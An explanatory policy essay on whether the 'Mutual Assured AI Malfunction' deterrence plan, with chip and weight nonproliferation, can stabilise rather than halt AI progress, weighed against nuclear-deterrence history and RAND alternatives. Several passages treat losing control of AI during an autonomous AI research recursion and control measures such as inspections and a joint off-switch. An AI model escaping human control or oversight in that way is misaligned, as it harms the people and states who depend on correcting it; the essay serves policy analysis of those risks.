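# Whether AI nonproliferation and deterrence measures can stabilise AI progress rather than halt it

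## What it means to stabilise AI progress rather than halt it

Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Security analysts worry that a state that built it first might dominate all the others, and that a state that built it carelessly might lose control of it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a plan for handling both dangers, and says in its conclusion that the plan's measures "do not halt but stabilize progress" in AI.

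The measures are deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Deterrence means Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals respond to any state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips, dangerous capabilities and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) away from rogue actors, such as terrorist groups and small pariah states. Competitiveness means growing stronger through AI, for instance by manufacturing chips at home and writing laws for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). In *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*, Varun Krovi, executive director of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, called the paper "a call to action" and urged policymakers to put it into practice. A government that did so would want to know exactly which AI work it was agreeing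 to stop.

### The research loop at the centre of the plan

Most of what Hendrycks and colleagues want to prevent would come about through an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research in which many AI systems design their successors. The term excludes research in which AI helps people, which is already routine.

Hendrycks and colleagues begin their illustration with a single AI that does world-class AI research at about 100 times human pace. Ten thousand copies working around the clock would, on paper, do a million researcher-years of work in one calendar year. In practice the copies would compete for compute, the processing power (mostly specialised chips in datacentres) that they need to run and to test their ideas, and some experiments cannot be hurried. But the argument does not depend on reaching a million. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that even a tenfold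 overall speedup would fit a decade of AI progress into a year.

A tenfold speedup would be large, but many experts consider it plausible. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technology in general would develop more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Rendall and colleagues also report the sceptics' reply that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production.

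A tenfold speedup in AI progress could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose one state is three months ahead and starts a recursion at that speed, while its rival continues at the ordinary pace. A year later the leader has added ten years' worth of progress and the rival has added one, so the gap has grown from three months to nine years and three months. This is roughly why Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, are not reassured by two critics' observation that the United States and China are probably only months apart. The calculation assumes that the rival neither steals the new models nor starts its own recursion. Some analysts think espionage would make any such advantage short-lived.

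This process could end in what Hendrycks and colleagues call a strategic monopoly, a lead so large that one state could impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. The lead might come from a particular weapon, such as a working missile defence, but Hendrycks and Khoja put more weight on the leader's ability to keep inventing and fielding new weapons faster than anyone could respond. They also think a recursion is a likely way for people to lose control of AI, since humans would have so little part in the work. So a state has reason to fear a rival's recursion whether it succeeds or goes wrong.

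### Mutual assured destruction

MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara set out the reasoning in a 1967 speech in San Francisco, *Mutual Deterrence*. He defined assured destruction as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing a surprise first strike. This ability had to be both real and believed by the other side. The United States therefore kept 1,000 Minuteman missiles underground, 656 missile launchers on 41 submarines, most of them hidden at sea, and about 600 long-range bombers. McNamara estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. He feared a first-strike capability, meaning the power to eliminate an opponent's retaliatory forces before they could be used. If both sides can retaliate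 after a first strike, launching one is suicidal. Even defences can upset this arrangement. In a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written for the 1968 budget, McNamara judged that an American missile shield would almost surely lead the Soviets to expand their offensive force to offset it. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting such shields.

MAIM shares the name and some of the purpose of nuclear deterrence, which threatens punishment after an attack. But MAIM threatens to disable an AI project before it is finished, and Hendrycks and Khoja accept that this makes it a form of preemption.

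### Three meanings of "stable"

Stabilising AI progress could mean at least three things. The first is a steady pace, in which capabilities grow without sudden jumps that outrun safeguards. The second is a balance between states, in which none gains a decisive lead over its rivals. The third is crisis stability, in which neither side would gain by striking first in a tense moment.

Nuclear strategists have also struggled to define stability. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, complained that governments constantly invoke "strategic stability" but hardly ever define it. Edward Warner, a Pentagon representative at arms-control talks with Russia, had noticed people using the phrase to mean anything from the absence of incentives to use or build nuclear weapons to generally peaceful and harmonious relations. Under Acton's narrower definition, a crisis is stable if neither side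 has, or thinks it has, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1960 described how a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" could push two states into a war that neither wanted. In a crisis over AI, the first strike could also be sabotage of a datacentre.

One word covers all three kinds of stability because a single event could break them together. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips that could help states reassure one another, describes the sequence. An early lead in AI speeds up further AI development, the balance of power shifts quickly, the new technology threatens existing deterrents, and other states feel pressure to act before this feedback loop begins. The leading state also has reason to rush and take risks.

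Still, the three can come apart, and a policy that secures one may do nothing for another.

The pace of AI progress and the balance between states can vary independently. Two evenly matched states can both advance quickly, while a state that owned nearly all the advanced chips could advance slowly and still outpace every other state.

In nuclear planning, balanced forces and crisis stability repeatedly failed to go together. McNamara projected that by 1971 the United States would have 656 submarine-launched missiles against 127 to 244 on the Soviet side, and about twice as many heavy bombers. Yet he estimated that if the United States struck first that year, the Soviet reply would still kill 28% of Americans, so striking first would be a terrible idea despite the American advantage. He noted that the Soviets nonetheless seemed to regard the American arsenal as a first-strike threat and were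 moving missiles into hardened silos. Balanced forces can also be unstable. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) found that merely cutting the American and Soviet arsenals might make a first strike more tempting, since the types of weapon and how each side based them mattered more than the totals.

People most often confuse pace with crisis stability. A slow shift in power can still end in war. As Rendall and colleagues observe, analysts since Thucydides have counted uneven growth among the causes of war, and a state that sees itself falling behind over ten years has that long to consider attacking. Nor does rapid progress necessarily favour striking first. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, in which case states would still be able to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues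 caution that states might still be quick to attack if they wrongly believed a disarming strike was possible, a risk that exists at any pace.

Hendrycks and colleagues promise to stabilise progress, which suggests a steady pace, but most of their plan works on relations between states. The threat of sabotage protects the balance, and agreed steps of escalation are meant to keep a crisis from getting out of control. Only the opposition to a recursion directly affects how fast capabilities grow, by ruling out the most likely cause of a sudden jump. Nonproliferation to terrorists doesn't fit any of the three meanings very well. It addresses the harm that small groups could do with AI at any given level of capability, and a government might want it even if the pace, the balance and the crisis incentives were all fine.

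Competitiveness is harder to reconcile with a balance. Krovi's statement for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund presents the strategy as a way "to ensure U.S. leadership". This does not outright contradict a balance, since a lead need not be decisive, but a Chinese reader may see it differently. According to Acton, much of the Chinese literature treats balance and symmetry as part of the definition of strategic stability, and some of it concludes that the classic concept cannot apply to countries as unequal as China and the United States. A government that thinks this way would see an American lead preserved partly by chip controls as a source of instability.

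### What would continue and what would stop

Under the plan, most AI work carries on. Companies continue to run consumer services, and people continue to use AI to help with research, including research on AI. Businesses and armed forces adopt it as fast as they can, which Hendrycks and colleagues favour because they regard economic and military strength as part of the strategy. They want to stop a bid for strategic monopoly through a recursion that no other state supervises.

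This approach restricts a use of AI rather than a level of capability. It would allow a very powerful model to answer customers' questions, but would not allow many copies of the same model to design the next generation without human involvement. In principle, that leaves room for a great deal of progress.

Halting a recursion would also stop several leading companies from taking their planned next step, even if their existing products stayed online. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most frontier AI companies, those building the most capable models, are planning for a recursion, and they quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI on the advantages of having AI do the research.

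Hendrycks and colleagues arrive at this position after rejecting three others. The first is a hands-off strategy, with no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. Its supporters would sell chips to whoever can pay and let companies publish their model weights. They argue that limits hold back innovation and that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues think this strategy would give dangerous capabilities to terrorists and hostile states.

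A voluntary moratorium would stop AI development either immediately or once tests found hazardous capabilities such as hacking. One objection is that armed forces want exactly the capabilities that would trigger the pause, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Other work defends a moratorium, including *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), which uses game theory to examine when stopping would serve a state's own interests.

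The monopoly strategy would gather chips and researchers into one national project and try to reach superintelligence first. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme. The programme's stated goal was artificial general intelligence, which would match the best humans at most cognitive tasks, but Hendrycks and colleagues treat the proposal as a bid for monopoly. They argue that satellites would spot such a facility and that rivals would have strong reason to attack it. The ambition has persisted despite their criticism, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

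Hendrycks and colleagues also include a table comparing low, medium and high levels of control. This is more useful than treating racing and stopping as the only options, but the levels don't measure the speed of progress. A national crash programme could control its chips and staff very tightly while still advancing frontier AI as fast as possible.

### The halt inside the plan

Hendrycks and colleagues expect mutual threats of sabotage to produce a stalemate that postpones superintelligence, which is in some tension with the paper's sentence about not halting progress. While the stalemate lasts, progress towards superintelligence, the kind that matters most to their argument, has stopped.

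Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM should forestall destabilising projects "for some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence that they can verify more reliably. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a later period of growth and easier relations in which several states together supervise a slow recursion, take few risks with it and negotiate how to share the benefits. On this reading, stabilising AI progress means that ordinary AI development continues, unsupervised recursion stops, and a supervised version may begin later. A hospital buying diagnostic software would barely notice the restrictions, but a company whose business plan depended on automated research would call them a halt, with some justification.

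The postponement also depends on superintelligence requiring a recursion. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, Michael Mazarr expects it to emerge unevenly from "a thousand incremental steps", probably over a longer period than some forecasters suggest. If he is right, human researchers with AI assistants might reach superintelligence without doing anything the plan forbids. Rivals would then have to either accept superintelligence or threaten the ordinary research that the plan was meant to leave alone.

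Hendrycks and Khoja also defend a more modest standard, under which MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. A state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its datacentres from sabotage, leaving less money for research. The threat of sabotage would then only slow it down.

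## The case that sabotage threats and supply controls can steady AI development

The argument for MAIM combines a prediction that great powers will sabotage each other's most threatening AI projects, even if nobody plans for it, with a recommendation that governments should plan for it, so that the threat of sabotage holds everyone back without starting a war. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, calls these "descriptive" and "normative" MAIM (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) and says that responses to MAIM have sometimes confused them. Someone could accept the prediction but reject the recommendation, and conclude instead that datacentres need better protection against sabotage.

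### Why a rival would step in

Hendrycks and colleagues think a state is in danger whether a rival's superintelligence project succeeds or goes wrong. So the state can decide it wants the project stopped without first settling the hard question of whether people can control a superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that a loss of control would threaten the rival's allies too, so even they might want the project stopped.

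This leaves out a third possibility, in which the developer keeps control but gains less power than everyone feared. Delaney takes it seriously, because even an early superintelligence might fail to disable every nuclear weapon. Few defence ministries would want to count on this outcome. Hendrycks says in a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), that a relaxed rival would have to bet that no destabilising breakthroughs remained for a superintelligence to find.

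Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed that Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote to accompany the paper, makes the case to American readers with a scenario in which China has pulled ahead of American companies and is close to a recursion. The United States might then reasonably threaten cyberattacks on Chinese datacentres, whether or not China could control what it was building. Hendrycks and Schmidt expect Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin to reason the same way about an American project. They add that Russia has more reason to interfere because Putin has little chance of getting there first.

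Hendrycks and Khoja think an American promise to use a superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. Delaney explains that once a state has a decisive advantage, the international pressure that normally makes governments keep their word no longer works on it. The United States could try to build the promise into the AI itself, by training it to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor without the same restriction. Delaney doubts that Washington would accept such a tight constraint.

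Some critics doubt that governments would see the danger in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology, even when the stakes are low. This is a good answer about preparation, but a weaker one about whether a head of government would order the disruption. Hendrycks also cautioned, in the interview with Frazier and colleagues, that he was describing where the world might be later and that Chinese officials were not yet talking this way.

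### Why large projects are hard to hide or protect

The threat of sabotage only works if rivals can find a project and reach it. Satellites would spot a giant datacentre, and Hendrycks points out that people would also notice if several hundred top researchers went missing.

Protecting the project would also be difficult. Hendrycks and Khoja list the weaknesses as they stood in September 2025. Frontier AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacentres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Powerful states could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. Security at most AI companies was "remarkably lax". A state could fix some of these weaknesses, but that would take time and money it could otherwise spend on developing AI faster than its rivals.

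A rival also needs time to notice and respond. According to Delaney, if AI improves too suddenly, the rival finds out too late, and if it improves too slowly, the leader may never gain an advantage worth fearing. MAIM suits the cases in between, where a recursion takes months to years to produce a superintelligence, and Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections fall in that range. So MAIM partly depends on the steady pace it is supposed to protect. A large, unexpected improvement in algorithms could advance a project beyond the point where anyone could stop it.

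### How the threat produces restraint

The leading state has to assume that some rival will disable its project before completion. It would then have spent a fortune and provoked a crisis without gaining a monopoly. A sensible government would therefore avoid the most provocative kind of project and work on something its rivals could tolerate.

The leader also has to worry about every capable rival, since any one of them could stop the project. Suppose three rivals each have an independent 60% chance of succeeding. The project survives only if all three fail, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. In reality the odds of survival would be higher, because a defence that stopped one rival would often stop the others, but a project with several determined enemies is still a poor investment.

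The simplest form of this arrangement requires no treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM "the default" because states only have to recognise the position they are in. But both sides would have to show restraint. Delaney notes that if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. A China worried enough to attack American projects would probably also accept limits on its own work in exchange for an American slowdown.

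MAIM does most to steady the pace of AI development by slowing both sides down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that mutual deterrence has this effect, whereas a race makes each side speed up its own work.

How likely is all this? Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps, with the United States in the lead and China as the rival:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70% likely).
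- China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%, if the first step holds).
- The United States backs down and does not risk a world war (about 60%, if the first two hold).

Multiplying these three figures gives about 25%, which is well short of what most people mean by a default. The figures are one researcher's judgements, and small changes to them affect the result a lot. For example, 80% at each step would give 51%.

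### Acting before the project is finished

Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote in Time that the United States must make clear that any destabilising AI project "will provoke retaliation". Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja proposed preemption instead of retaliation, comparing it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

The change helps Hendrycks and Khoja answer Peter Wildeford and Delaney, who had argued that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, lacks reliable retaliation and confidence about who carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither. A state disrupts a rival's project because it sees an imminent threat, so nobody has to survive a first strike and hit back. And a developer who expects anonymous sabotage has as much reason to hold back as one who expects sabotage from a known enemy.

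The answer is sound within its limits, but it makes the nuclear comparison much less reassuring. A state can safely wait under mutual assured destruction, whereas under MAIM it loses its chance to act if it waits too long. Any crisis stability has to come from keeping the sabotage limited and from both sides having enough information not to panic.

Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, warned that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja agree this could happen, but blame the pursuit of superintelligence, which they expect to frighten rivals with or without MAIM. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leader's work or stealing its models. They therefore compare organised sabotage with disorganised sabotage, and think the organised kind is safer.

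That comparison is fair if the prediction is right. But if rivals would otherwise have tolerated an American or Chinese lead, preparing sabotage could create a new danger.

Since MAIM only has to gain some years, Hendrycks and Khoja think it could be worthwhile even against a state that insists on racing. Rivals could push that state towards less risky ways of developing AI by reserving their most severe threats for a recursion. If it refused to negotiate and fortified its datacentres after repeated warnings, they would at least know its intentions.

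### The escalation ladder and the measures around it

An escalation ladder is a list of hostile steps ordered from mild to severe. Hendrycks and colleagues start theirs with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on datacentres and, finally, wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks calls physical attacks "pretty needless", because a state could stop a project without them.

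To help keep a crisis stable, the escalation ladder needs to be common knowledge. A government that discovers sabotage at one of its datacentres must decide whether it is a warning or the start of a war. If both sides know the order of the steps, a low one is easier to read as a warning, and there is time to negotiate before the next. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that early sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line if talks fail to. They want governments to keep discussing those lines as the technology changes, though critics question whether anyone can draw them clearly enough.

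Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to build large datacentres in remote places. They borrow the idea from nuclear strategists, who came to prefer aiming missiles at military bases rather than cities. An attack on an isolated datacentre would kill fewer people, and the victim's government would face less public pressure to hit back, which helps crisis stability. The lower death toll also makes the threat of attack more believable, but it may make leaders more willing to carry it out.

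Another measure is a mutual agreement not to fortify datacentres, modelled on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile shields to keep each side vulnerable to the other. The agreement would mainly protect the balance between states, because no state could pursue a monopoly behind defences that its rivals could not get through. It would also make a crisis less dangerous by keeping options short of missile strikes usable. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be "dangerously unstable".

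Inspections would help states avoid attacking the wrong target. From outside, a datacentre used to answer customers' questions may look much like one used to design a new generation of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage as leverage to obtain inspections. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed surveillance flights over their territory to show that they were not preparing an attack. More speculatively, they suggest that an AI system could examine a datacentre's work and report only whether it complied with the agreed limits, so that the owner would not have to show its code to a foreign inspector.

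Inspections would improve crisis stability by reducing false alarms, and therefore mistaken attacks. They also do more than any other measure to keep ordinary AI progress going. Without them, a nervous state might treat every large datacentre as a threat, which would leave permitted research as exposed to attack as forbidden research.

The most demanding idea is a joint off-switch, which rival states could use to shut a project down. It would help preserve the balance between them by preventing any participant from taking the project for itself. It would also improve crisis stability, since states could stop the work without an attack. But a government would have to give foreign powers some control over some of its most valuable infrastructure, and the United States and China seem unlikely to agree to that early on.

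None of these measures caps the pace of AI development. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks assumes that companies will move as fast as they can and does not expect them to stop voluntarily. Competition would shift to areas such as chip manufacturing, robotics and drones.

### Why deterrence needs supply controls

Deterrence works by changing what someone intends to do. It needs a target that wants to survive, understands the threat and has something to lose. Rogue actors may not meet these conditions, so the plan tries to deny them the capability.

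Nonproliferation also helps deterrence by keeping the number of players small. Suppose each state with the power to disable AI projects has a 5% chance, in a given crisis, of attacking by mistake. With three such states acting independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 14%. With ten, it is about 40%. Having several rivals strengthens deterrence because at least one is more likely to respond to a threat, but adding more also raises the risk of a mistaken attack, particularly if some are irrational.

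Hendrycks and colleagues propose three kinds of control. Compute security keeps advanced chips with legitimate users, and the op-ed in Time suggests tracking chips somewhat as governments track uranium. Information security protects model weights and sensitive research from theft. AI security builds safeguards into models so that customers cannot easily use them to make a pathogen. Governments already control dangerous materials that also have peaceful uses. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks what countries do with nuclear material, and the Australia Group, an association of governments, coordinates export controls on ingredients for chemical and biological weapons.

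Hendrycks thinks the United States and China could cooperate on controlling some AI capabilities even while threatening each other's projects, because different capabilities worry them for different reasons. They share an interest in controlling AI with expert knowledge of viruses, because it would add little to a superpower's strength but could let a small group threaten millions of people. They also have good reason to fear each other's progress on AI that could find submarines hidden at sea. Such an AI would be of little use to most terrorists but could upset the nuclear balance.

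Frazier challenged this by asking whether China might let militants in the Middle East have advanced AI to draw the United States into a war there. Hendrycks thought this would be imprudent because advanced capabilities tend to come together in the same model, so China would struggle to give its partners a useful tool that couldn't also be used against China. His argument is plausible for biological weapons, to which China is itself vulnerable. He was less definite about other capabilities.

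The plan deliberately stops short of security that could keep out a superpower. Hendrycks argues that dismissing the many Chinese nationals at American AI companies, or requiring every employee to get a security clearance, would badly damage the companies. He adds that security that strong would take many years to build, and that succeeding would make the standoff less stable, because rivals who could not see into a project would have to guess what it was doing. Delaney accordingly lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that would suit someone who prefers MAIM to an American race.

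The plan calls for security strong enough to stop a terrorist group but weak enough to let in Chinese intelligence, which is an awkward standard for security engineers to work to. A superpower that can see inside a company may also be able to steal its models. Theft might help the balance by preventing a large lead, but the country that stole the models would then have to protect its copies from terrorists too.

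### The way out of the standoff

Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff to last for decades. They hope states will grow rich enough from ordinary AI to value trade and good relations more than a bid for dominance. This easing of hostility would allow the slow, jointly supervised recursion with which their plan ends.

Joint supervision and shared benefits are meant to remove the reasons for sabotage. A state that can watch the work and help decide when to pause it has less reason to fear that the work will go out of control, and a guaranteed share of the results gives it less reason to fear being dominated. Hendrycks told Frazier that states would block a recursion unless it happened under such conditions, and that this would come "much later on".

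Hendrycks and Khoja try to explain how deterrence could lead enemies to seek agreements on joint supervision. Governments are unlikely to open their datacentres to inspectors out of goodwill, but they might do so to avoid attacks on those facilities. In their account, states would first rely on espionage for information, and inspections would gradually replace it. Formal limits on AI development would then become realistic, because wary states will not agree to a halt unless they can detect cheating and stop it.

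Delaney agrees that how long the standoff can last depends on verification. Both sides could be patient if each could verify that the other was not preparing a secret breakout. Otherwise, each would worry about one and be tempted to move first.

The recommendation depends on whether the wait would be worth the risk. Delaney suggests comparing three outcomes: a standoff that escalates to nuclear war, a standoff that leads to a negotiated slowdown, and an American race that China does not resist. In a simple version of the comparison, a future shared with China and a future dominated by the United States are assumed to be equally good if people solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Nuclear war and failed alignment are assumed to be equally worthless.

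Let *r* be the chance of solving alignment during a race, *s* the chance during a slowdown, and *w* the chance that MAIM ends in nuclear war. MAIM is then the better choice if

(1 − *w*) × *s* > *r*.

If a slowdown raises the chance of solving alignment from 50% to 70%, MAIM is worth up to about a 29% risk of nuclear war. If it raises the chance only from 65% to 70%, the acceptable risk falls to about 7%. These numbers are illustrative, and anyone who considers nuclear war worse than the other failures should accept less risk. The case for MAIM is strongest if extra time makes AI much safer, so two people who agree about how MAIM works can still disagree about whether to attempt it.

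### What would have to work in practice

The plan makes six practical demands on the governments that adopt it.

1. **Detect a dangerous project.** A state needs to learn of a rival's recursion early enough to interrupt it. It also needs to know what its own companies are doing. Hendrycks warned in the interview that China might have more insight into American AI companies than the American government did, since Washington had stopped requiring them to report.

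2. **Tell it from ordinary use.** Finding a large datacentre is much easier than knowing what the computers inside are doing. The difference matters most when AI systems already do much of the research and the remaining question is how much people still contribute.

3. **Disable it without war.** The sabotage has to delay the project long enough to matter, and the victim has to respond by negotiating. An attack that costs the project a week might be enough to anger the victim without making anyone safer.

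4. **Keep the supply from rogue actors.** Chips, model weights and dangerous capabilities all need controls, because a group that cannot buy a datacentre might still steal a finished model. The controls also have to keep working as AI becomes cheaper to build and run.

5. **Leave permitted progress valuable.** States must be able to gain wealth and security from AI without a recursion. If the permitted work is worth little, or a rival might attack it anyway, they have less reason to respect the limits.

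6. **Provide a way out.** States need a believable route to joint supervision and shared benefits before the standoff breaks down. A government that expects to remain behind permanently has reason to gamble on a secret project, and so does one that expects its rival to cheat.

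## The case that resilience and reassurance are safer than sabotage threats

Several analysts at RAND share the aim of reaching superintelligence without a great-power war, but think that threatening to sabotage rivals makes one more likely. RAND has a line of research devoted to preventing conflict over advanced AI, which it describes in *Stability*. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, argue that humanity cannot realise the benefits of AI unless relations between rival states are stable enough. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, criticised MAIM in the month it appeared, and Mazarr restated their objections in 2026 when he set out an alternative.

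Rehman and colleagues do not believe that the United States or China could strike the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a research programme. This is a strong objection to threatening a country's whole AI sector, but a weaker one to the cyberattacks and covert sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues prefer, because delaying one project may only require breaking into one company's systems. However, a company that loses a datacentre can move its work to another, so delaying a project by years rather than weeks would require hitting many more sites.

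Rehman and colleagues also doubt that any government would know enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war, partly because AI development has no obvious threshold at which to attack. Suppose Chinese intelligence learns that an American company has moved half its chips from serving customers to research. The company might be starting a recursion or training its next product. If China waits, it may lose its last chance to stop a recursion, but if it attacks, it may start a crisis over a commercial product. American officials know that China faces this choice, so they have reason to hide the work, hurry it or disable China's cyber units first. Rehman and colleagues fear that such mutual suspicion would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

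They think states would be especially tempted to hurry, because a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then prevent the attack. MAIM would therefore reward speed rather than a steady pace. They also doubt that the threat would deter a determined state, partly because sabotage would leave it little worse off than if it had stopped voluntarily.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an attacker would have something definite to look for, a recursion. They also object to Rehman and colleagues' description of sabotage threats as "unilateral and coercive". They argue that the state pursuing total dominance is the coercive one and that its rival is defending itself. They expect governments to come to agree, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Governments may accept the principle and still disagree about a particular case. An American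 president who thought an American project was harmless would regard Chinese sabotage of it as an attack.

### How MAIM reverses nuclear deterrence

Mazarr thinks MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the nuclear stand-off it is named after. That stand-off kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be always able and ready to do so. Mazarr concedes that the superpowers tried to escape this predicament by exploring first-strike weapons and plans for fighting a nuclear war, but says their senior leaders always recognised that a large-scale nuclear strike would be futile.

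Hendrycks and Khoja can accept much of this. They describe the nuclear parallel as a teaching aid and base their argument on the features of AI, so the objection that MAIM inverts nuclear deterrence does not prove that MAIM would fail. But the objection does remove the most reassuring evidence for MAIM. Nuclear deterrence relied on weapons that could survive an attack, so decades without nuclear war provide little evidence about how rivals would behave if they threatened to attack early.

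The closer precedent is American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which Hendrycks and Khoja chose themselves. It shows that states will use sabotage and force to hold back a rival's technology. But the United States and China could each retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have.

### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. AI might transform one industry and hardly change another, and he doubts that great intelligence will have straightforward effects in fields as complex as biology or strategic decision-making. Even breakthroughs would take years to add to a country's power, because scientists have to validate discoveries and factories have to make the goods. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*,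 similarly suggest that AI may take longer to change the ranking of nations than some enthusiasts claim.

If Mazarr is right, no country will suddenly find itself at another's mercy. He is more worried about a growing series of separate dangers, such as a terrorist using AI to invent a pathogen, or a model causing serious harm that nobody intended. Few of these would come from a rival great power, so sabotaging Chinese datacentres would do little to protect Americans from them.

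The plan has four parts, beginning with **restraint and reassurance**. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Washington could make this official doctrine, be more open about its plans, and refrain from using new AI capabilities to subjugate other countries. Mazarr admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough. He wants the promises to be a foundation for further steps, including cooperation against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons.

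**Intelligence and awareness** means learning as much as possible about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, and noticing early when a model is out of control or someone is misusing it. Mazarr expects this information to become more important than reports on rival armed forces. Although he considers intelligence on AI too poor for MAIM, improving defences requires less certainty than sabotage does. If an analyst is 60% sure that China is pulling ahead in cyberweapons, Washington should improve its defences, but that is far too weak a reason to bomb a datacentre.

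Continued investment would keep the United States from falling decisively behind in frontier models and in what society needs to use them well. Mazarr thinks a country confident of its position is less likely to act desperately. But China can follow the same advice. If each side is unsure how advanced the other is, both may spend extra to be safe, which would speed up AI progress. Resilient Equilibrium could protect the balance between states this way, but it has no mechanism for steadying the pace of AI progress.

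Mazarr puts the most weight on **societal resilience**. This includes protecting the AI industry so that nobody can disable it with a surprise attack. It also includes a national programme of much stronger cybersecurity, disaster recovery, practice at running essential services when some systems are down, and work on aligning and controlling AI.

Resilience could also be an economic advantage. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that countries are competing for the net benefits of AI, meaning the gains minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex, tightly connected systems will sometimes fail however carefully people run them. Small differences in these costs compound over time. If AI would make two equal economies grow by 6% a year, but accidents took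 1 percentage point off one and 3 points off the other, the first would be about 47% larger after 20 years, even if both had identical models.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

Mazarr also wants attackers to expect retaliation through a wide range of tools, which would serve the same purpose as missiles that survive a nuclear strike. A victim cannot retaliate without knowing who was responsible, so Mazarr makes identifying attackers one of the tasks of his intelligence programme. Hendrycks and Khoja could set this problem aside because fear of anonymous sabotage can hold a developer back.

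A harder problem is that he wants governments to be open about their intentions but also to hide and disperse parts of their AI infrastructure. A Chinese official who discovered a hidden American datacentre would probably not be reassured.

### AGI Rideout

In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies a similar idea to how the United States should prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The strategy aims to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards. Frelinger and Mueller say explicitly that it is not a strategy for winning the race to AGI or restricting the pace of progress.

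Their target is the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. An anonymous blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), lists the assumptions that Frelinger and Mueller find in the case for an all-out American sprint:

- The United States will get there first.
- The advantages will come quickly.
- Rivals will not take destabilising action to prevent it.
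- The resulting monopoly will last.
- The disruption to society will be manageable.

Each could be true, but the sprint relies on all five. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about one in three.

Rideout would mainly have the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter the new weapons that rivals build with AI. If China used AI to design a much better drone swarm, for example, the United States would work on defeating the swarm and leave the Chinese laboratory alone. American officials would have to respond quickly to whatever a research project produced, but they would not have to decide when the project itself had become intolerable.

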